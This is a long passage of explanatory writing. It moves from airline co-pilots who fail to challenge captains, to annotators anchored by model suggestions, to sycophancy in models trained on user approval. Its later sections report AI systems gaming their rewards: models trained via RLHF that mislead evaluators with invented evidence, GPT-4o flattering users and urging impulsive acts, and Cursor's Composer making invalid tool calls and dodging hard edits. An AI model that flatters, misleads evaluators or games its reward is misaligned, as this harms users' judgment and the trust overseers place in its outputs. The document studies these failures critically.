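| 17:50 | Flight engineer: fifteen more minutes would "really run us low on fuel here" | Just under 5,000 | 22 minutes | Had him tell the company they would land with 4,000 pounds |
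| 17:56 | First officer: "How much fuel you got now?" | 4,000 | 18 minutes | Sent the engineer to check on the cabin |
| 18:02 | Flight engineer: "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | 3,000 | 14 minutes | Said "Okay" and discussed what to do if the gear collapsed |
| 18:06 | First officer: "We're going to lose an engine" | Not stated | Not stated | Asked "Why?" |

The captain intended to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds of fuel. At 17:49 he knew that he had 5,000 pounds, and another 16 minutes of flying would use about 3,500, leaving 1,500. The flight engineer warned him that the plan would leave them short, but did not tell him how many minutes of fuel they had. At about 18:01, when the aircraft was five miles from the airport, the first officer accepted an instruction to turn away from it, and nobody objected. The first officer gave a direct opinion only after an engine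 had failed, when he told the captain to get the aircraft on the ground.

The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to what the other two crew members told him. It said that they had either not fully grasped the danger or failed to convey it. It could not determine which, but thought they would have mentioned the time remaining if they had been aware of it. Later accounts are often more definite. A sidebar in AVweb's reprint, for example, states that the first officer knew the aircraft was low on fuel and failed to express his concern convincingly.

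If the crew did not grasp the danger, all three men were absorbed in the same problem, and a braver first officer would have had little to add. The fuel gauges were an independent check because their readings did not depend on what the captain wanted to hear. But he needed to know how long the fuel would last, and someone had to work that out and tell him.

The NTSB also pointed out that when a first officer does not challenge a decision, the captain may conclude that it was sound. The captain in Portland heard five remarks about fuel in under twenty minutes, but no one told him that his plan was wrong until the engines began to fail.

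### How often crews fail to challenge a mistake

The NTSB's 1994 review gives a better idea of how common this is than two famous accidents can. It covered all 37 major accidents of US airlines between 1978 and 1990 that the NTSB had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. (One was officially an incident.) The review identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

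Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so each flies about half the time. Yet the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. The NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which bad weather, mistakes on the ground or a captain's decision to take over might explain the imbalance. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If both pilots flew equally often and with equal risk of an accident, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

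An authority gradient would produce this imbalance, because a captain can easily correct a first officer who is flying badly, while a first officer may hesitate to correct a captain. But the imbalance could also arise because flying takes attention away from decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the aircraft themselves. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

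Crews were much less likely to challenge a bad decision than a procedural error. In the records, nobody challenged 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that should have been abandoned, compared with 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as missing a checklist. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) to the FAA suggests that a missed checklist item is plainly a mistake, but a decision is a matter of judgment, so a first officer who questions it may seem to be challenging the captain's authority. Most of the unchallenged decisions were also failures to act. When a captain doesn't break off an approach, the first officer has no clear moment to object and may wait, hoping the captain will do it soon.

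As in the Portland report, the NTSB could not tell whether the silent crew members had seen the error and kept quiet or had missed it. The review also covered only flights that went wrong, so its figures leave out first officers who spoke up in time to prevent an accident.

In 7 of the 16 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. At four airlines it used for comparison, only about 3 to 11 per cent of flights had a newly paired crew. In another NASA simulator study, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than those who had not. Familiarity therefore seems to help in a cockpit, whereas long-serving chief executives seek somewhat less outside advice. Pilots who know each other may find it easier to object, or they may just coordinate better.

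Experiments can separate rank from some of these other influences. In a 1971 study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, airline captains in a simulator pretended to become incapacitated during the approach to landing. Some co-pilots did not take over in time, and the simulated aircraft hit the ground. They had every reason to act, and the captain was doing nothing to stop them, but they had to recognize that a superior still sitting at the controls was no longer flying.

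In the 1950s the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave three-man US bomber crews problems to solve, first alone and then together. In one, they had to work out how much a man makes if he buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. (The answer is $20.) Pilots who had the right answer were the most likely to get the crew to accept it, followed by navigators and then gunners. Pilots have no special knowledge of horse trading, so deference to expertise cannot easily explain the result. Higher-ranking men may have argued more confidently, though, and a wrong answer had no consequences for the crew.

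### Why a co-pilot who shares the danger stays silent

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 airline pilots and cabin crew about occasions when they had felt they should speak up. Respondents said they had stayed silent on half of these occasions, mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment or felt pressure to keep the flight running. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, were silent most often. The figure of one half is approximate, because respondents were recalling their own conduct and may remember some occasions better than others.

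In *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, Geraghty draws on this survey and earlier research by Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, and concludes that differences in power have a greater effect than gender or culture on whether people speak up.

Fear of a rebuke explains a co-pilot's silence about small problems better than his silence before a crash. The worker in Prendergast's model reports more honestly the more he minds being wrong, and a co-pilot who is wrong could die. Suppose he considers a fatal crash 100,000 times as bad as a rebuke. If objecting would prevent the crash, he should object and accept the rebuke whenever he thinks the chance of a crash is above 1 in 100,000. A co-pilot who weighed the risks this way and still said nothing would have to be almost certain that the captain was right.

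Suppose the flight engineer at Tenerife thought it equally likely that the runway was clear or blocked, and believed that the captain was right about such things 99 times in 100. After the captain's "Oh, yes", he could reasonably lower his estimate of the chance that it was blocked to 1 in 100, but that would still be 1,000 times the level at which he should object. These figures are invented, and nobody calculates like this during a take-off, but they show that reasonable respect for the captain's experience does not by itself justify silence when a mistake would be fatal.

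The junior officer seems never to weigh the risk of a crash against the risk of a rebuke. The officer may be looking at the same faulty light as the captain, may take the captain's calm as a sign that all is well, or may have only a few seconds to decide. A promise not to punish anyone would do little to help in any of these cases. People who trust an AI system's answers may stay quiet for similar reasons.

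### Training crews to object

These accidents led to a kind of training called crew resource management, or CRM. According to AVweb, the NTSB had found in the 1960s and 1970s that some captains treated their crews as underlings who should speak only when spoken to. After the Portland crash, the board recommended assertiveness training for all airline crews. NASA did much of the early research on CRM, and United was among the first airlines to adopt it.

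A rule requiring crew members to speak up was not enough. United's operations manual of June 1978, six months before the crash, already told them to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The flight engineer could have believed he was obeying this rule when he read out the fuel level. CRM is meant to help crew members speak up and give warnings that are harder to miss.

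One technique is to raise a problem in set steps. A crew member points out a fact, then states a concern, then proposes an action, and finally uses an agreed emergency phrase or takes control. At Portland the flight engineer could have moved from "three thousand pounds left" to "I'm worried, that's less than fourteen minutes" and then to "we need to turn for the runway now". Because everyone has practised the same steps, a junior officer who moves to the next one is following a procedure, and the captain has less reason to take it as an insult. Many airlines also teach that a pilot should take over if the other is flying dangerously and doesn't respond to two challenges. This applies whether a captain is ignoring advice or has collapsed without anyone noticing.

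CRM also trains captains to explain the plan before a flight and ask the others to speak up if they see a problem. Unlike Machiavelli's prince, a captain needs to hear about dangers he has not asked about. Captains also learn to divide the work when something breaks, so that one person keeps watching the fuel while another deals with the fault. Dividing the work this way would have helped at Portland even if nobody there was afraid to speak.

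Confidential reporting lets co-pilots raise a problem without going through the captain. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes and hazards from US pilots and removed the pilots' names before sharing what it learned. NASA does not employ or license these pilots, so they have less to fear from it than from their airline or the FAA. The reports arrive too late to help the flight concerned, but they can reveal a problem that many crews have kept quiet about.

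### Has the training worked?

There is good evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training improves attitudes, and fairly good evidence that it improves behaviour. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of the training in 2001 and found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and often worked together better afterwards, though much of this was observed in simulators. They could not establish whether it had made flying safer.

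The best-known success came in July 1989, when an engine on a United DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and destroyed the hydraulic systems that moved the controls. The crew and an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger worked out together how to steer the aircraft to a crash landing at Sioux City. More than 100 people died, but almost 200 survived. AVweb credits training in crew resource management (CRM). The case shows that a crew can share decisions well under extreme pressure, though nobody knows how the same people would have done without the training.

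Flying became safer as CRM spread. The NTSB cites a passenger death rate on US airlines of 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78, 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. But better aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control could also have contributed, and part of the decline came while few airlines offered the training. In 1991 the FAA was still considering whether to require it.

Serious accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether CRM prevents them. The NTSB's 37 accidents average about 14 every five years, and if CRM had halved that to 7, the drop could still have been due to chance. Comparing airlines is difficult because those that adopted the training early may already have cared more about safety, and once nearly all airlines had adopted it, few were left for comparison.

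Crew resource management (CRM) could not have prevented most accidents. *Human Factors*, by the GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, examined accidents at the ten largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30 per cent of the accidents that the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated in detail, and only some of these involved poor teamwork.

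Bienefeld and Grote surveyed airline crews after decades of crew resource management (CRM) training, so their finding that crew members stayed silent half the time is discouraging. However, no similar survey exists from before the training, and silence may once have been much more common. Bienefeld and Grote recommend different training for different groups, because a first officer and a purser have different reasons for keeping quiet.

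## Human raters who see the model's answer first

When people who label data or grade outputs for AI developers see a model's answer first, they often accept answers they would not have given themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which a number or answer someone has already seen influences a judgment that was meant to be independent. Similarly, a co-pilot who has just heard a confident captain may stop looking for the mistake, although a model cannot punish raters for disagreeing.

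### Why developers show raters a suggestion

Developers need many examples labeled with the correct answer to train and test models, and labeling them from scratch is slow. In pre-annotation, a model labels every example first, and people then confirm or correct its labels. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), this can cut weeks of work to days.

Researchers use the same method on their own material. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a language model tagged 257 papers by topic, and reviewers checked each tag against the text and looked for topics the model had missed. Reviewers who only check the model's tags can remove wrong ones but won't add missing ones. *ECCV Caption* (2022) uses the term "model bias" for the distortion that arises when people see only the candidate labels a model has picked.

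This problem predates chatbots. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) examined collections of sentences whose grammar people had marked by correcting a program's output. The corrected markings stayed too close to the program's output and could be less accurate than markings people made unaided. Researchers were using such collections as the standard for testing similar programs.

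### How a model ends up graded against itself

Suppose that a model labels 100 items, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Raters leave the 80 correct labels alone, fix 10 of the wrong ones and accept the other 10. The developer then uses the result as the answer key for a test. The model's labels match the key on 90 items, so its measured accuracy is 90 per cent, although its true accuracy is 80 per cent. If a model is right on a share a of the items, and raters accept a share s of its errors, then

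measured accuracy = a + s × (1 − a)

Scoring against the key also hides progress. A new model that labelled all 100 items correctly would disagree with the key on the 10 accepted errors and score 90 per cent, the same as the old model. If the developer used the labels for training instead of testing, the new model would learn 10 of the old model's errors as correct answers.

A key that is 90 per cent correct may still be better than one made by unaided people, but its errors all favour one model. Suppose that people answer the same 100 items, this time yes-or-no questions, without help and get 15 per cent wrong at random. The model would agree with them on about 71 items (80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.15). A developer who knew the raters' error rate could recover the true figure:

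(0.71 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.80

Applying the same correction to the anchored key, which has an error rate of 10 per cent, gives 100 per cent. The correction works only when people's errors are unrelated to the model's.

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how much raters agree. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when all the raters have seen the same suggestion.

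### Labels for conversations about vaccination

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions in an experiment with 410 paid online annotators. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccination and community support. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

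One group worked unaided. Three others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted on the form. The ranges in the table cover these three groups, but the figures for GPT-4's score and the single label come from the plain-text group.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
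| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.32 higher with the same labels because the answer key had changed. When Llama 3.1, another language model, supplied the suggestions, its own score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

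The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination in the unaided labels, but it tied for second in the labels made with suggestions.

About 12 per cent of annotators failed questions that tested whether they understood the task, with no significant difference between the groups, so those who saw suggestions had not simply stopped reading. They felt more confident but did not work faster. Their extra time may be due to an additional question asking them to rate the suggestions.

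It is less clear that the assisted labels were worse. Unaided annotators often disagreed about these excerpts, and random disagreement lowers a model's score, as the 71 per cent in the example shows. The unaided score of 0.47 may therefore understate GPT-4's ability, and some of its suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. The assisted score of 0.79 is not a fair measure either, because GPT-4 helped to write the answers.

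A second model may not be a reliable check on the first. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed more with each other (0.62) than either set did with the labels from unaided people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found the same pattern in a different set of texts and concluded that the models probably share a bias.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Beck and colleagues chose a task with a definite right answer, so they could count the errors that people missed. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure beside it that was said to come from an AI, and the worker had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models had made in earlier work. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had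 a wrong figure.

Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of figures that broke a rule about what to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers therefore remove most of a model's careless slips, but its conceptual mistakes are the most likely to end up in an answer key.

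Half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy was similar (68 per cent, compared with 66). A little extra work discouraged objections even though nobody had reason to fear making them.

The worker in Prendergast's model agrees with the boss because he is rewarded for it. In this study, the researchers offered half the workers a bonus for accuracy, and it made no clear difference. The bonus was only £0.75, and only the most accurate tenth could get it. But if the workers were already doing their best, as Beck and colleagues suspect, even a large reward for honesty would not have helped much.

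Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Their views were measured by a survey that some of them had answered at least a week earlier. This suggests that more errors would get through if people came to trust AI more. However, workers whose first three figures were wrong were no more careful afterwards than those whose first three were right. Their trust seems to have come more from general attitudes than from this AI's record, at least over ten tables.

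The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how many errors reviewers miss but not how many they would have made on their own.

### When seeing the model's work helps

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did include an unaided group. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked online raters to check whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this work. The next table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its accuracy on these was only about 60 per cent.

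| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 70% |

(The 45 per cent is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

The quotations helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts made raters follow it whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A bonus for accuracy did not stop them from relying on it too much.

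The best results came from dividing the work between the fact-checker and people. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences. When people decided the 280 uncertain cases by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when they could also see the quotations.

By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75 to 83 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than raters who saw no model output.

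Less experienced raters may gain more from seeing the model's answer first. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who saw suggested labels were more accurate and agreed with one another more than students who did not. They also corrected many of the model's mistakes, though the paper warns that people may accept more errors as they come to trust a model that is usually right.

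Suggestions therefore improve labels when they supply something the rater lacks and the rater can still recognize bad ones. Even then, the labels are a poor test of the model that made the suggestions. In the worked example, raters raised the labels' accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, but the model's measured score was still wrong.

### Evaluators and models trained to win approval

In the studies so far, nobody had trained the models making the suggestions to persuade these particular raters. Training on human approval could also make a model's wrong answers harder to reject. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

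One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgments of either similar arguments or chatbot answers in general. The other wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because the evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. All earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers they judged correct.

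| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In the worked example, if raters accepted 65 per cent of a model's errors instead of 41 per cent, its measured accuracy would rise from 88 to 93 per cent while its true accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

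Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness does not explain the increase. The trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

Later work has weakened the result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred words. About 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left, and the reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

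Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up the reward had risen but accuracy had not. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two training runs. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody has shown how much this mattered.

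Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was deliberate, since real evaluators often cannot check everything either. That is reasonable to study, but the 2024 paper did not mention the choice and presented the training as standard. The experiment shows that a model can become more misleading when neither it nor its reward model can see the evidence, but it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

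### Keeping some judgments independent

A developer can use pre-annotation for most items and still measure a model fairly by having people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. The sample need not be large. If the model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, a sample of 400 items gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, which is enough to show that a measured 90 per cent is too high. Several people should label each item in the sample to make the labels reliable.

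*RITE* (2026), which tests how AI agents cope with faulty data, used blind labels to check an automatic judge. Three people viewed each of 100 attempts at a task and recorded whether the agent had succeeded. The software locked their answers before showing them the judge's verdict and reasons. The majority of the three agreed with the judge on 76 attempts. After seeing its reasons, they accepted its verdict in 84 per cent of individual responses. Only the first figure is independent evidence, and the two are not directly comparable because the first counts majorities and the second counts individual responses. The judge was also stricter than the people, who counted the attempt as a success in 22 of the 24 blind disagreements when the judge did not.

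Reviewers who check mainly difficult items need to adjust their results for that selection. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can spot research designs that someone has made worse. Its reviewers concentrated on items that the strongest models had failed, so the researchers weighted the results to reflect the full set and estimated that 86 per cent of the items were valid.

When raters see the model's answer only after recording their own, every item still gets an independent human judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order with annotators who looked for clues about speakers in several languages. An expert then reviewed the disagreements and found that the model had caught some clues people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. This approach keeps much of the benefit of a second opinion but loses most of the time saved by showing the model's answer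 first.

AI judges need the same protection. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had eight models grade material with and without information about an earlier score. Seven gave lower scores when they had that information.

A developer can plant errors to estimate what share of mistakes raters miss. In the worked example, raters corrected 10 labels. If they also missed half of the planted errors, the developer could divide 10 by 0.5 and estimate that the model had made 20 errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image collections, made this kind of correction for an annotator who worked blind. On items with known answers, the annotator never rejected a correct label but passed 29 per cent of the wrong ones.

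The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose a model makes 20 conceptual errors and reviewers catch 31 per cent of them, as in the emissions experiment, or about 6. If the developer planted only swapped digits, which reviewers catch 82 per cent of the time, the developer would estimate that the model had made fewer than 8 errors.

For some tasks, the developer can wait for an independent check, such as testing whether a program works. The programming problems in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had an average of about 34 tests each, far more than the two used for the reward or the handful that evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. For tasks like identifying the themes in a conversation about vaccination, no later event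 will settle the answer, so a developer has to rely on blind labels from several people.

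## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and other products trained on users' reactions

When a developer trains a model on users' reactions, users judge answers to their own questions, which may be about their plans or beliefs, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' reactions to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

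OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together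 they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering falsehood, while users' ratings score the falsehood 2 points above the correction. If the ratings carry 20 per cent of the total weight, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. Raising their weight to 30 per cent cuts that lead to 0.1 points. A second increase of the same size, to 40 per cent, puts the falsehood 0.2 points ahead.

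Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through its sets of test questions and gave it to a small number of users. The results were good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules discourage it. Some of the experts who try each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

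The trial with users was a weak check on this update. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such trials, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A more flattering model could therefore do well in the trial without giving better answers. OpenAI gave less weight to the experts' impressions, which did not depend on users' ratings.

Nobody in this episode feared GPT-4o or wanted its favour, so users had nothing to gain by faking a thumbs-up, and most of the ratings were probably sincere. They were still a poor training signal, because they recorded whether people liked an answer, not whether it was accurate or good for them. Making it safe for people to be honest might have helped Saddam Hussein, but it would have made no difference here.

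How much the ratings contributed is less certain. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then described a combination of changes and called this explanation an "early assessment". Neither account includes results from training the same model without the ratings. OpenAI also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

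### Why approval favours agreement

Researchers had suspected for years that training models on people's approval rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

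The same team collected 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging someone else's mistake.

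Some kinds of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 was trained on these scores with reinforcement learning, while choosing the highest-scoring of several answers reduced other kinds. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so approval can't be the only cause.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports a similar test of more recent, publicly available reward models. The researchers took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and compared the average scores. The replies that agreed scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from larger batches made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

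The paper also derives how far training shifts a model. If the training is light, then approximately

change in the share of agreeing replies = β × p × (1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

Here p is the share of replies that agreed with the mistake before training, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If the model agreed half the time, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. If it agreed 2 per cent of the time, p × (1 − p) is about 0.02, so the same reward shifts the model only about a thirteenth as much. Training on users' approval therefore does the most damage on questions where the model already agreed with the mistake about half the time.

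The researchers conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A user who believes something false may mark down a correction that a neutral rater would accept. The researchers did not test this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings would be riskier to train on than the judgments of paid raters.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from experiments on personal advice. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those given the sycophantic chatbot became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality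 and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the replies that distorted people's judgment.

Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among the conversations users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users choose what to rate, so these figures may not represent all users.

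The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many of these users regretted it, and a common reaction was "it wasn't me". A rating given when Claude produces the draft can't reflect regret that the user feels after sending it.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has published the kind of figures that are missing from OpenAI's accounts. Users of its Meta AI chatbot react with a heart to about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

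| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model trained on expert raters' choices. The score fell by 16 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the training maintained helpfulness, though Han and colleagues recommend the milder version.

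The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the number of hearts the reward model predicted correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with the number users gave. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals.

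Users also gave hearts to very few replies. A 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues treated a reply without a heart as a negative example, but a user may leave no heart on a good answer.

### Code that users keep or reject

Cursor updates its programming model, Composer, as often as every five hours. It can use signals closer to a measured result, such as whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. Jackson and colleagues report that in a live comparison, training on these signals made edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies 3.13 per cent less common. Responses also came 10.3 per cent faster. Cursor had first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model, and found it "highly effective".

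Cursor has described two ways Composer's training went wrong. One involved the calls Composer makes to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer wasn't penalised for failing a task if it had made one. This pushed Composer towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

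The other fault was that Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for asking a question. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance is worth −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request was clear. Composer began asking questions instead of making difficult edits. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that it was editing less and changed the reward.

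Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder with real users, because people who need working code will object when a model cheats, whereas cheating on a simulated task just earns a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. GPT-4o's reward did not meet that condition, because the ratings rewarded agreement that harmed users.

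The condition is easier to meet in programming. A programmer can run the code and soon find out whether it works, while someone whose business plan ChatGPT has praised may wait years for a comparable test. But people also keep code they have not read closely, and a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to reflect such a flaw. Updating every few hours therefore lets Cursor correct visible mistakes quickly but does not help it find hidden ones.

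### Users who notice the flattery

Users also helped to expose the fault in GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" but does not say how much the complaints mattered compared with its own monitoring.

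Complaints can reveal problems that ratings miss, because a person may enjoy one flattering answer and give it a thumbs-up, but realize after twenty that the praise means nothing. ChatGPT's users could also criticize it in public without losing anything.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people detect sycophancy, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users asked other AI models the same question, or reworded it and looked for contradictions. Others drew on what they already knew. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all.

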